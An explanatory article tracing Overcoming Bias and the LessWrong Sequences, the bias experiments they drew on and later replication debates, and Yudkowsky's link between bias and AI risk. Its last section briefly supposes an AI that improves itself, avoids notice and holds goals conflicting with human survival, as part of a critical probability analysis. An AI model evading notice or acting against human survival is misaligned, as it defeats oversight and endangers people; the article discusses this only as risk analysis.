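# Overcoming Bias, the LessWrong Sequences and the use of bias research by the rationalist community

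## What were Overcoming Bias and the Sequences, and where did they come from?

Overcoming Bias is a blog about why people believe false things and how they might believe fewer of them. The economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in November 2006 with a handful of other authors, and for a little over two years the two men wrote most of it. Yudkowsky's essays there, together with those he wrote in 2009 for its offshoot LessWrong, are known as the Sequences. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works on the dangers of advanced AI, published an edited selection of them as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The people and organisations that gathered around these writings are now usually called the rationalist community.

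Much of the raw material came from experimental psychology.

### The heuristics and biases programme

Around 1970 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the heuristics and biases programme, a line of experiments in which researchers infer mental shortcuts from the errors they cause. These shortcuts, called heuristics, give quick and often good answers but err in predictable ways. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, as opposed to random error or ignorance. Bensinger explains the difference in *Biases*, his introduction to the 2015 book, with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten balls and guesses the mix will often be wrong, but the errors fall on both sides of the true mix and shrink with more draws. If the white balls are heavier and sink, the draws lean towards red, and drawing more may not help.

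Tversky and Kahneman (1974) reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that most people think a random English word of three or more letters is more likely to start with r than to have r as its third letter. In fact, r is more common as the third letter. Their explanation is that people try to recall examples of each kind, find that "road" comes to mind more easily than "car", and judge frequency by ease of recall. They named this shortcut availability. It usually works, because common things are usually easier to recall. It fails here because people can search their memory by first letter much more easily than by third letter.

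The error on a single question like this could have other explanations. A stricter test is to vary how easily the examples can be recalled and see whether the error changes too. In another of the experiments, subjects heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it had more men or more women. They thought it had more of whichever sex had the more famous names.

An experimenter needs a right answer to judge whether someone has made an error. For the letter question, a count of English text provides it. For judgments of probability, the standard is probability theory, above all Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should shift a belief. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the belief is true as if it is false. Changing one's probabilities in this way is called Bayesian updating.

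Tversky and Kahneman used the rule to test whether people take starting odds into account. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the 100 comprised 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse, so the starting odds of an engineer were 7 to 3 for the first group and 3 to 7 for the second. The same sketch should multiply both groups' odds by the same factor. Whatever that factor is, the first group's odds should end up (7/3)², or about 5.44, times the second's. Instead, the two groups gave almost the same answers. With no sketch, they correctly put the probability of an engineer at 0.7 and 0.3. With a sketch that carried no information either way, both groups said 0.5.

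A second standard is calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true value, they should miss about 2 times in 100. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people missed about 30 times in 100, and scoring rules that rewarded good calibration did not remove the problem. People with extensive training in statistics avoided elementary mistakes but still made similar ones on subtler problems.

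The 1974 article ends by suggesting that a better understanding of heuristics and biases could improve people's judgment, and Overcoming Bias began from the hope that this was true. Tversky and Kahneman did not test the suggestion, and their results on incentives and experts are a reason to doubt it.

### How Yudkowsky and Hanson came to the subject

Yudkowsky came across this research by chance while trying to work out how to build an AI. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he recalls finding a web page, adapted from slides introducing behavioural economics, that mentioned some of the results without references. He was so startled that he wrote to ask the page's author whether this was a real experiment or just an anecdote. The author sent him a scan of "Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper". The pair's 1974 article cites two of their papers from 1973. If Yudkowsky gave the names in their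 printed order, he received the one on availability, which is the source of the letter question.

Yudkowsky also knew of *Judgment Under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases*, a 1982 volume that Kahneman and Tversky edited with Paul Slovic. It reprints Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article as its introduction. But the book was not online, and Yudkowsky was trying to get by with only what was online. This annoyed an acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, who bought him the book. In a comment under the Overcoming Bias version of *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Gilliam dated his annoyance to 2002–2003, said the book was his donation to the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013), and admitted that he had never read it himself.

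By Yudkowsky's own account, the research convinced him that the ordinary scientific good sense he had picked up from the physicist Richard Feynman left out a great deal, and it introduced him to psychologists who treated Bayes as the gold standard. *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, changed his thinking more. After reading it, he saw probability theory as a set of laws rather than a handy tool, and he threw out his existing designs for a safe AI because they fell far short of that standard. He adds that he often cannot recall the order in which things happened to him, so this neat story should be treated with some caution. Tversky and Kahneman had proposed a less formal standard for rational judgment. They pointed out that a gambler who believes tails is "due" after a run of heads can hold perfectly consistent probabilities, so a rational person's judgments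 must also fit with everything else the person believes, which no simple formal procedure can check.

Yudkowsky also had a more practical motive. Around 2001 he had set up SL4, a mailing list for discussing the far future and AI, and LessWrong's history page records that he was often frustrated with how people on it reasoned. On 4 June 2006 he sent that list and several others the drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. One chapter was about AI, and the other introduced heuristics and biases, which Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, described as "the experimental psychology of reproducible errors of human judgment". He advised anyone planning to read both to start with the one on bias. That August, in an SL4 argument about one of Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiments, Yudkowsky, in *The Conjunction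 Fallacy Fallacy*, told his opponent to read the manual, which he identified as *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. In the published chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned newcomers that the results might "startle and dismay" them, much as they had once startled him.

According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, Hanson earned master's degrees in physics and philosophy, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and completed a doctorate in social science before he became an economist at George Mason. Since 1988 he has worked on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as estimates of how likely those events are. He helped design one inside the company Xanadu in 1990, one on the web in 1994, and one for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA between 2001 and 2003. He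 has also written academic papers on why people disagree and how they deceive themselves when they do.

The two backgrounds suggest different ways to deal with bias. A prediction market pays people for being right and charges them for being wrong, so it can give a good estimate even if many traders are biased. Yudkowsky wanted individuals to reason better. His first post on the new blog compared rationality to a martial art, arguing that people can train their minds as they train their muscles.

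### The blog, 2006 to 2009

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006 as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom directed. An early notice, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), described Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and two other authors as transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities. It also reproduced Hanson's statement of purpose, in which he wrote that people's minds lean towards overconfidence and wishful thinking and, worse, tend to convince them that they have noticed and corrected these biases "when we have done no such thing". He proposed to spend a bit less effort on each topic and a bit more on the general problem of being less biased. The subjects he listed included statistical tools and social institutions as well as psychology.

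The warning in the middle of that statement has some experimental support. Bensinger describes a study in which people predicted that knowing a painting was by a famous artist would sway their opinion of it. It did, but they still said afterwards that their assessments had been objective. This is a problem for any blog with that purpose, because readers who learn about biases may only become better at spotting them in others.

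LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts by nine authors in the blog's first 25 days, with posts on all but one day. Hanson wrote half of them, the programmer Hal Finney nine and Yudkowsky five. The topics ranged from prediction markets and the politics of academics to whether suburbs are friendlier than cities. Within the first week, three of the authors disagreed about what a bias is. Bostrom called it a non-rational factor that pushes beliefs systematically in one direction, Hanson preferred "cheaply avoidable error", and Yudkowsky thought observed patterns of error were a better guide than any definition.

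Yudkowsky then wrote a growing share of the posts. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a conversation MIRI published, he recalled writing a post a day for two or three years. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, the blog had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, and the topics drifted more widely over time.

Yudkowsky left Overcoming Bias in February or March 2009 (histories disagree on the month) to found LessWrong, a community blog where readers could also publish. His old posts became its first content, arranged into "sequences" by theme, and he recruited some of the first users from SL4. According to the EA Forum, the site's purpose is to improve both epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) and instrumental rationality (acting effectively towards one's goals). Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his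 own blog.

### The book of 2015

*Rationality: From AI to Zombies* contains 333 of Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009, in 26 sequences lettered A to Z. He wrote a post a day for two years or more, so he must have written at least twice that number. Rob Bensinger of MIRI helped to organise the book and wrote the introductions. In the release announcement, *Rationality* (2015), he said readers had long complained about the lack of a standard order, because the original posts linked to one another in "a complicated, looping web". The book has about 600,000 words, roughly as many as *War and Peace*. MIRI let readers pay what they wanted, including nothing.

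The book opens with a sequence on bias called "Predictably Wrong", and Bensinger gives two reasons for starting there. People who cannot trust their own brains have trouble trusting anything they work out with them, and biases offer the most direct view of how human thinking works and where its limits are. He does not think that reading lists of biases makes people less biased, so the book explains why good reasoning works and how the brain falls short of it. To support this approach, he cites research on the sunk cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because of what one has already spent on it. Years of financial work experience made no difference to people's susceptibility, but taking more accounting courses reduced it. This is a reasonable argument for teaching principles, but it gives little support to this particular book, which is very different from an accounting course.

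Most of the book is about subjects other than bias. The first of its six parts moves from bias to a Bayesian account of belief and evidence. The second covers motivated reasoning, in which people argue for what they already want to believe. In the third, on evolution, brains and the use of words, Yudkowsky describes the human mind as one of many possible goal-directed systems. The fourth part covers physics and consciousness, and the fifth covers the nature of value. In the last, Yudkowsky recounts his own worst philosophical mistakes and then considers how groups might teach and practise rationality.

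### The community around the essays

LessWrong grew quickly, and at its peak it had more than 15,000 pageviews a day, according to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*. Its software resembled that of the discussion site Reddit. Scott Alexander, who later wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was among the regular contributors who joined early.

Many readers came to the Sequences through fiction. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a science-minded retelling of J. K. Rowling's books, uses many of the same ideas, and MIRI timed the release of the 2015 book to coincide with the novel's end. In the comments on the announcement, one reader said the people most interested in the Sequences were those he had already got hooked on the novel. Another had hoped to give the book to friends and relatives but decided it would not work, complaining that its vocabulary assumed too much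 and that its frequent use of religion as an example of error would put off a religious family. Bensinger agreed about the vocabulary, but said the attitude to religion was so thoroughly "baked into" the essays that removing it would mean writing a different book. The exchange suggests that the essays had by then reached people who were at ease with mathematics and philosophy and mostly not religious.

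The forum was busiest from 2011 to 2013. Many of its core members then stopped posting, which LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* attributes partly to success elsewhere. A community that met in person was growing in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012 to teach rationality in workshops, did most of its work offline, and well-known writers left for their own blogs. The sources disagree about what Yudkowsky did. According to LessWrong's history, MIRI had enough supporters by then for him to return to AI research, but according to EA Forum he turned mainly to fan fiction. By 2015 the site had a fraction of its earlier activity, but its ideas had spread. In the LessWrong wiki's entry *Rationality*, Bensinger presents the book as an introduction to the thinking behind MIRI, CFAR and much of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and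 argument to look for the most effective ways of doing good.

A full-time team relaunched LessWrong on new software in late 2017, and activity recovered. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure and took on other projects for the community. Overcoming Bias briefly had several authors again in 2012, when Hanson wanted to write a book and brought in Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman, but it has been his personal blog again since 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Hanson's more recent interests include falling fertility and what he calls cultural drift. LessWrong describes his blog as being about why people believe and do what they do, and why they pretend otherwise.

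## How did experiments on bias become a method of reasoning?

In his essays on bias, Yudkowsky tends to describe an experiment in which most people got a question wrong, work out how they would have had to think to get it right, and urge readers to make a habit of thinking that way. The essays discussed here all date from 2007, his first full year on Overcoming Bias.

### From findings to habits

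The best-known experiment in *Scope Insensitivity* concerns migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save the birds. The group told about 2,000 birds offered $80, the group told about 20,000 offered $78, and the group told about 200,000 offered $88. At the first group's rate of four cents a bird, saving 200,000 would have been worth $8,000. Psychologists call this scope neglect. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and base their offer on how the picture makes them feel. Another is that they are paying for the good feeling of having done their duty, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. People show similar neglect when human lives are at stake. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, people offered only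 about four times as much, $15.23 instead of $3.78.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to work out the value of one bird or one life, then multiply by the number at stake. One reader objected in the comments that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans does not have $1 million to save 100,000. That is a fair point about what people can give, and it suggests that the rule works better for choosing between two uses of the same money. Limited budgets do not explain the bird study very well, though, since most people can afford more than $88.

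Each group in that study saw only one number. To be consistent, people would have had to ask themselves, unprompted, what they would pay for ten times as many birds. Some people do seem to think like this. In a forecasting tournament, some participants estimated the chance that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would fall within three months, and others the chance that he would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%. The tournament's most accurate participants, the "superforecasters", gave 15% and 24%. (On other questions the ordinary forecasters paid more attention to the time frame, so this is an extreme case.)

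The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and had people rank statements about her by probability. Of 88 students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, a heuristic they called representativeness, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

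In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky is less interested in the Linda question, which anyone who has heard of it can get right, than in a 1982 experiment on professional forecasters. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a suspension of relations would follow. No forecaster saw both versions, and the second group gave higher probabilities. Yudkowsky argues that the second group needed to be alarmed by the word "and" itself, and to cut their estimate by a factor of at least four.

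Yudkowsky suggests counting improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If a president is as likely as not to cut support to local governments (1 bit) and very unlikely to support unwed mothers (4 bits), the two together add up to 5 bits, or a probability of 1 in 32, assuming that neither event makes the other more likely. People instead seem to average the plausible part with the implausible one. In another of the experiments, subjects bet on a sequence of colours appearing in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Sixty-five per cent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, although the longer sequence is less likely. Starting from any given roll, the shorter one has a probability of 2/243, and the extra green multiplies that by two thirds. Yudkowsky wants readers to feel each added detail as a burden, even when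 they cannot calculate the probability.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In one study, students writing their final-year theses predicted that they would take about 34 days on average. Their average prediction if everything went as badly as it possibly could was about 49 days, and they actually took about 56 (Greenberg, 2015, *Predicting Using the Past*). Other students named a date by which they were 99% sure of finishing an academic project, and only about 45% of them finished by then.

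More careful planning does not seem to help. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Roger Buehler and colleagues in which one group of subjects wrote down exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a group that made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both finished about three days before, so the detailed plan had only made people more optimistic. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore to ignore what is special about the project and ask how long similar ones took, which psychologists call taking the outside view. Japanese students in another study had the information to do this but did not use it. They expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before, which was also when they said they had finished earlier essays.

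Yudkowsky calls this a fairly reliable fix, but only for projects that broadly resemble earlier ones. He excludes failures on the scale of Denver's airport, which opened 16 months late.

### The standard behind the rules

Multiplying, charging for details and looking up past cases are all ways of getting closer to the answers that probability theory would give. Yudkowsky's most general statement of what the theory requires is *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be a hypothesis and E a possible piece of evidence, so that ¬E means that E does not turn up. Then

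P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|¬E)P(¬E)

The left side is the current probability of H. The right side is the average of the two probabilities one might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The textbook name for this is the law of total expectation.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a supplier is close to bankruptcy. She puts the chance that its next delivery will be late at 0.2, and a late delivery would raise her estimate of bankruptcy to 0.7. This leaves her no choice about what a punctual delivery would mean:

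0.30 = (0.7 × 0.2) + (P(H|¬E) × 0.8)

P(H|¬E) = (0.30 − 0.14) / 0.8 = 0.2

A punctual delivery must lower her estimate from 0.30 to 0.2. Her estimate then has a one in five chance of rising by 0.4 and a four in five chance of falling by 0.1, so the expected change is zero. If she plans to stay at 0.30 after a punctual delivery, her expected estimate is 0.14 + 0.24, or 0.38, and she should already hold that estimate before any delivery comes.

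So she cannot count both outcomes as support for her suspicion, and she cannot set up an investigation that she expects, on average, to make her more confident. The investigation can be likely to make her slightly more confident, but only if it also has a small chance of making her much less confident. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A wicked life was taken as proof of the accused's guilt, but so was a good life, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Spee could see the problem because he met many of the accused, whereas someone following a single trial would hear only one half of the argument. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

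The manager cannot use the equation to check whether 0.30 was a sensible starting value, because someone who started at 0.90 could satisfy it just as well.

### Learning about bias can make things worse

Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she must apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She replied that the finding was great and she would use it all the time.

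He tells the story in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, where his main evidence is a 2006 paper by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. They found that people with strong political views rated arguments for their own side more highly, even when encouraged to be objective. Their subjects spent more effort attacking arguments against their views than arguments for them, and when they could choose their sources, they chose ones that agreed with them. Their views moved further apart after they read a balanced set of arguments. Politically knowledgeable subjects were more prone to these biases because they knew more that they could use in counter-arguments.

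Learning a list of biases can also give people more ways to dismiss arguments they dislike. Yudkowsky describes an acquaintance who learned that experts are overconfident, dismissed them all, and then made an elaborate forecast of his own. After Yudkowsky explained to him how clever arguers fool themselves, the man accused Yudkowsky of being a clever arguer without pointing to any particular flaw. Yudkowsky calls an objection that works equally well against any claim a "Fully General Counterargument". He resolved never to mention overconfidence to an audience without first explaining motivated reasoning. Taber and Lodge studied political knowledge, so their finding supports his worry about knowledge of biases only by analogy. His own anecdotes are more directly relevant, but there are only a few.

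### Training people or changing institutions

Practice with feedback may work better than warnings. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained various unknown quantities, showed them how often they had missed, and then asked about new quantities. The share of true values outside the ranges fell from 34% to 19%, a large improvement for so little training, but still far above the ideal of 2%.

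Yudkowsky took results like this as a reason to look for better training. Hanson has put more of his effort into prediction markets, which can work without such training. Suppose a market sells a contract that pays $1 if a project finishes on time. If the price is 60 cents and a trader has good reason to think the chance is 30%, she can sell the contract and expect to make 30 cents on each one. Her selling pushes the price down towards her estimate. Hanson has also proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters would choose the goals and the government would adopt the policies that, according to betting markets, are most likely to achieve them.

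A market does not depend on people noticing their own bias, which Yudkowsky's acquaintance could not do. But it needs a question with a clear answer, enough informed traders, and a payout date. Few people can get a market price for their thesis, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. For questions like these, people have to rely on their own judgment or that of their friends.

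### Gigerenzer's objection

The rules above assume that the experimenters were right to call these answers errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought most of them were not errors. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) objects partly on philosophical grounds. Many statisticians are frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. On this view, "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning because there is only one Linda, so people who answer the question oddly have not broken any law of probability.

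When asked about Linda alone, 85% of 142 subjects thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Klaus Fiedler instead asked how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. Only 22% of his subjects made the error of giving a higher number for feminist bank tellers, and 17% did so when he varied the number of women.

Changing the form of the question also made a large difference in a medical problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive is ill? Of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School, 18% gave the intended answer, 2%, and almost half said 95%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem using numbers of people: 1 in 1,000 is ill, and 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive. This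 makes the answer, about 1 in 51, easy to see, and 76% of Stanford students found it.

Overconfidence also depended on how the question was asked. Gigerenzer and colleagues had 80 people answer general-knowledge questions. The participants' confidence in each answer averaged 67%, but they got 52% right. When asked how many of the last 50 questions they had answered correctly, they estimated 52% on average, and the true figure was 53%.

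In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had found the effect of frequencies first. In their earlier experiment about a health survey, 65% of subjects made the conjunction error when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating numbers of people. They thought numbers help because people can see that one group is part of the other. If so, numbers should not help when each person sees only one of the questions. To test this, they asked one group of Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and another group how many were bank tellers and active feminists. The median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers, even though all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers.

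They dismissed the philosophical argument. They argued that most people would agree that a particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call anyone who denied it mistaken. A patient whose surgeon is 99% confident of success, they said, would be justifiably upset to learn that the surgeon is right only 75% of the time when that confident. Gigerenzer replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that he had never claimed frequencies make all cognitive illusions disappear, and that his models predict when frequency judgments will and won't be sound.

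For someone who wants to reason better, the two sides are closer than they sound, because taking the outside view means asking a question about frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky themselves equate the two, and use the idea to explain why people can be overconfident about each answer while knowing roughly how many they get right. *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, a July 2010 post, also presented the objection to LessWrong readers, including the Linda and medical results.

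### How well the Linda result has held up

Gigerenzer's colleague Ralph Hertwig had another explanation for the result. He thought some people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists, just as "We invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test this together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. For *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked different groups to estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig predicted that the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

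Each man was right some of the time. With Hertwig's wording, people still made the error when they also answered questions about other occupations, but not when they saw the target question alone. Neither man had expected this. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people stop judging by resemblance under some conditions.

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online, after registering their plans (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). They left out the extra questions, a change that should have favoured Hertwig, but the error still appeared with both wordings.

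| Average estimate per 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one extra question | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no extra questions | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five extra questions | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no extra questions | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

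Both teams also used a second character, James, a rebellious comic talent from a bohemian family. In 2001 people overestimated "Republicans and artists" in two of the three experiments. In 2021 they estimated 15.2 for that phrase and 18.4 for "Republicans", so there was no error. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, therefore records the outcome as mixed.

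This is weaker support than Yudkowsky's readers would expect. He wrote in *Burdensome Details* that a long series of experiments had "nailed down the standard interpretation" of the conjunction fallacy. He was also impatient with people who blamed the wording. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) quotes a passage in which he grants that experiments are open to question but complains that people use this objection to dismiss results they dislike. The objection was worth testing, even though the largest test went against it. The error is real, but whether it appears depends on the character and the setting.

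The rule about details holds however people answer questions about Linda or James, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. The experiments bear on how often people need the rule, and how confidently anyone can assume that an opponent with a detailed story has committed the conjunction fallacy. The outside view is more open to challenge from evidence, because it is a claim about which way of forecasting works better in practice, which only results can settle.

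### Yudkowsky's verdict in 2015

In his preface to the 2015 book, Yudkowsky listed his mistakes. The largest, he wrote, was that he had concentrated on theory and had not realised that the hard part of learning this way of thinking was working out how to practise it. The second was that he had chosen abstract, impressive-sounding examples because he wanted to help people solve big, important problems. He thought this was a mistake because skills need practice, and it is harder to practise on distant problems. He also thought he had written too much about rational belief and too little about rational action.

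He still believed the essays had helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably. By then he was leaving the problem of practice to CFAR.

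## What does the study of bias have to do with AI risk?

Yudkowsky links bias to the dangers of AI in two ways. He claims that people neglect the danger because of the same biases that psychologists find in the laboratory. He also proposes a strategy, which is to teach more people to reason well so that some of them will conclude that the danger is real and work on it. The strategy could work even if the claim is wrong, and vice versa.

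### Why people might ignore an existential risk

Yudkowsky makes the claim about judgment in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He wrote the chapter for people who assess existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Yudkowsky's first example is people who live on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people take fewer precautions, and the floods that still come do so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. He infers that people will also underestimate the risk of extinction, since nobody has ever experienced it.

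Films may shape people's judgments about things they have not experienced. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answers were 25 and 45, respectively, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. Yudkowsky suspects that a whole film has much more influence than a number on a wheel. He says that journalists who bring up *The Terminator* in stories about AI treat it as something that has happened once and might happen again, though they don't take it for a prophecy.

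People also let a general good or bad feeling about a technology determine both how useful and how dangerous they think it is. Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. He once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in detail, he still expected much the same benefits, but AI had become one of the technologies he worried about most.

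Yudkowsky's last example is an experiment, published in 1968, in which the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room. Of the people sitting alone, 75% left to report it. When three subjects sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. Subjects sitting with two confederates of the experimenters, who ignored the smoke even when the room became hazy, reported it 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people want to look calm, so each glances around discreetly and sees only calm faces. Yudkowsky thinks people who ask why nobody is doing anything about an existential risk may be making the same mistake.

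In decision theory, doubling what depends on a question doubles the value of information about it, and he thinks the value of clear thinking grows in the same way. But high stakes don't by themselves make people think clearly. Experimenters in China offered subjects the equivalent of three months' salary and still did not eliminate the bias they were studying. People make these mistakes because they don't know how to do better, so telling them that humanity's survival is at stake would not fix the problem.

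Yudkowsky therefore wanted people who assess such risks to know the research on bias, preferably as well as physics or biology. He cites Castle Bravo as a warning. This nuclear test was supposed to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because the physicists had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, and it killed at least one person.

### Seven safeguards, or seven steps to disaster

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Yudkowsky's example uses seven events. If they are independent of one another, the probabilities are

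all of seven events of 90%: 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

at least one of seven events of 10%: 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

He calls extinction in the next century a disjunctive event, meaning that any one of several disasters could cause it, including one that nobody has thought of. Reassurances are often conjunctive, meaning that they hold only if several things all go right. Someone might say that nanotechnological war is no threat because a UN commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading, and keep doing so until there is a shield against every possible attack. If safety depends on seven such things and each has a 90% chance of working out, the chance that all seven do is slightly less than even.

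A detailed story of AI catastrophe is a conjunction too. Suppose it has seven steps, including that the machine learns to improve itself, does so quickly and avoids notice. If each step has a probability of 90%, the whole story has a probability of 48%. The arithmetic favours the side whose prediction depends on fewer conditions, and working out which side that is requires knowledge of AI.

By December 2008, Yudkowsky had given three reasons to expect an AI to improve very fast, and he thought any one of them might be enough. He gave them during a long argument with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). First, computers might do the research that makes computers better. Second, human brains are much like chimpanzee brains but far more powerful, so small changes in design may bring large gains. Third, an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand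 times as much hardware, whereas humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees.

That makes rapid improvement more likely, but rapid improvement is not enough for a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the three routes has an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If disaster also requires that the AI's goals conflict with human survival and that nobody stops it in time, and each of these has a probability of 70%, the chance of disaster is about 32%. That is still frighteningly high, but it depends entirely on estimates that psychological experiments cannot supply.

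A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) criticized a talk in which Yudkowsky used the conjunction fallacy to discuss giant risks, calling the example ridiculous because "plausible" does not mean "probable". The words do differ in meaning, but Tversky and Kahneman had asked about probability, and in their dice experiment people bet on the less likely sequence with real money at stake.

### Bias on both sides

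The heuristics in the chapter could also make people worry too much. Yudkowsky reports that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which kills about 16 times as many, and their errors matched what newspapers chose to report. This research suggests that people would exaggerate the risk of a vivid event like a machine uprising. Films in which someone saves the world may make audiences complacent, but they may also have given some people an unreasonable fear of robots.

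Another limitation of the smoke experiment as evidence about AI is that Latané and Darley knew there was smoke, because they had put it there. With AI, people disagree about whether there is any sign of danger. Yudkowsky also admitted that psychologists had not yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks, so his explanation rested on analogy.

Yudkowsky knew that people could misuse research on bias. He warned that every true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will look like an example of at least one psychological error, so critics should address an opponent's factual mistakes before bringing up psychology. When the journalist Joel Garreau seemed to find a slow rise in machine intelligence a more mature and sophisticated scenario than a sudden one, Yudkowsky replied that the speed is a technical question that psychologising cannot answer.

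The same rule limits his own claim. If AI is very dangerous, bias may well explain why few people worried about it in 2008. But someone who thinks the danger is small can explain this more simply, by saying there was little to worry about, and the chapter gives them no reason to reject that explanation.

### Creating rationalists

In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a 2009 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky described a "not-so-hidden agenda". He argued that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, gain when people become more rational, because seeing the case for them takes a little more rationality than usual. He called his own institute, the future MIRI, an unusually extreme example of such a cause. After years of getting bogged down, he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists". He said it was fine that not all of them would take an interest in AI. He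 hoped that other causes would also work to create rationalists and that each would benefit from the others' efforts.

A few months earlier, he had told Hanson more bluntly that the world needed more people who could solve the mathematical problem of making AI safe, and that one way to get them was to have "math geniuses" read Overcoming Bias at fifteen and then wait a bit. He thought there was some early evidence that this was working.

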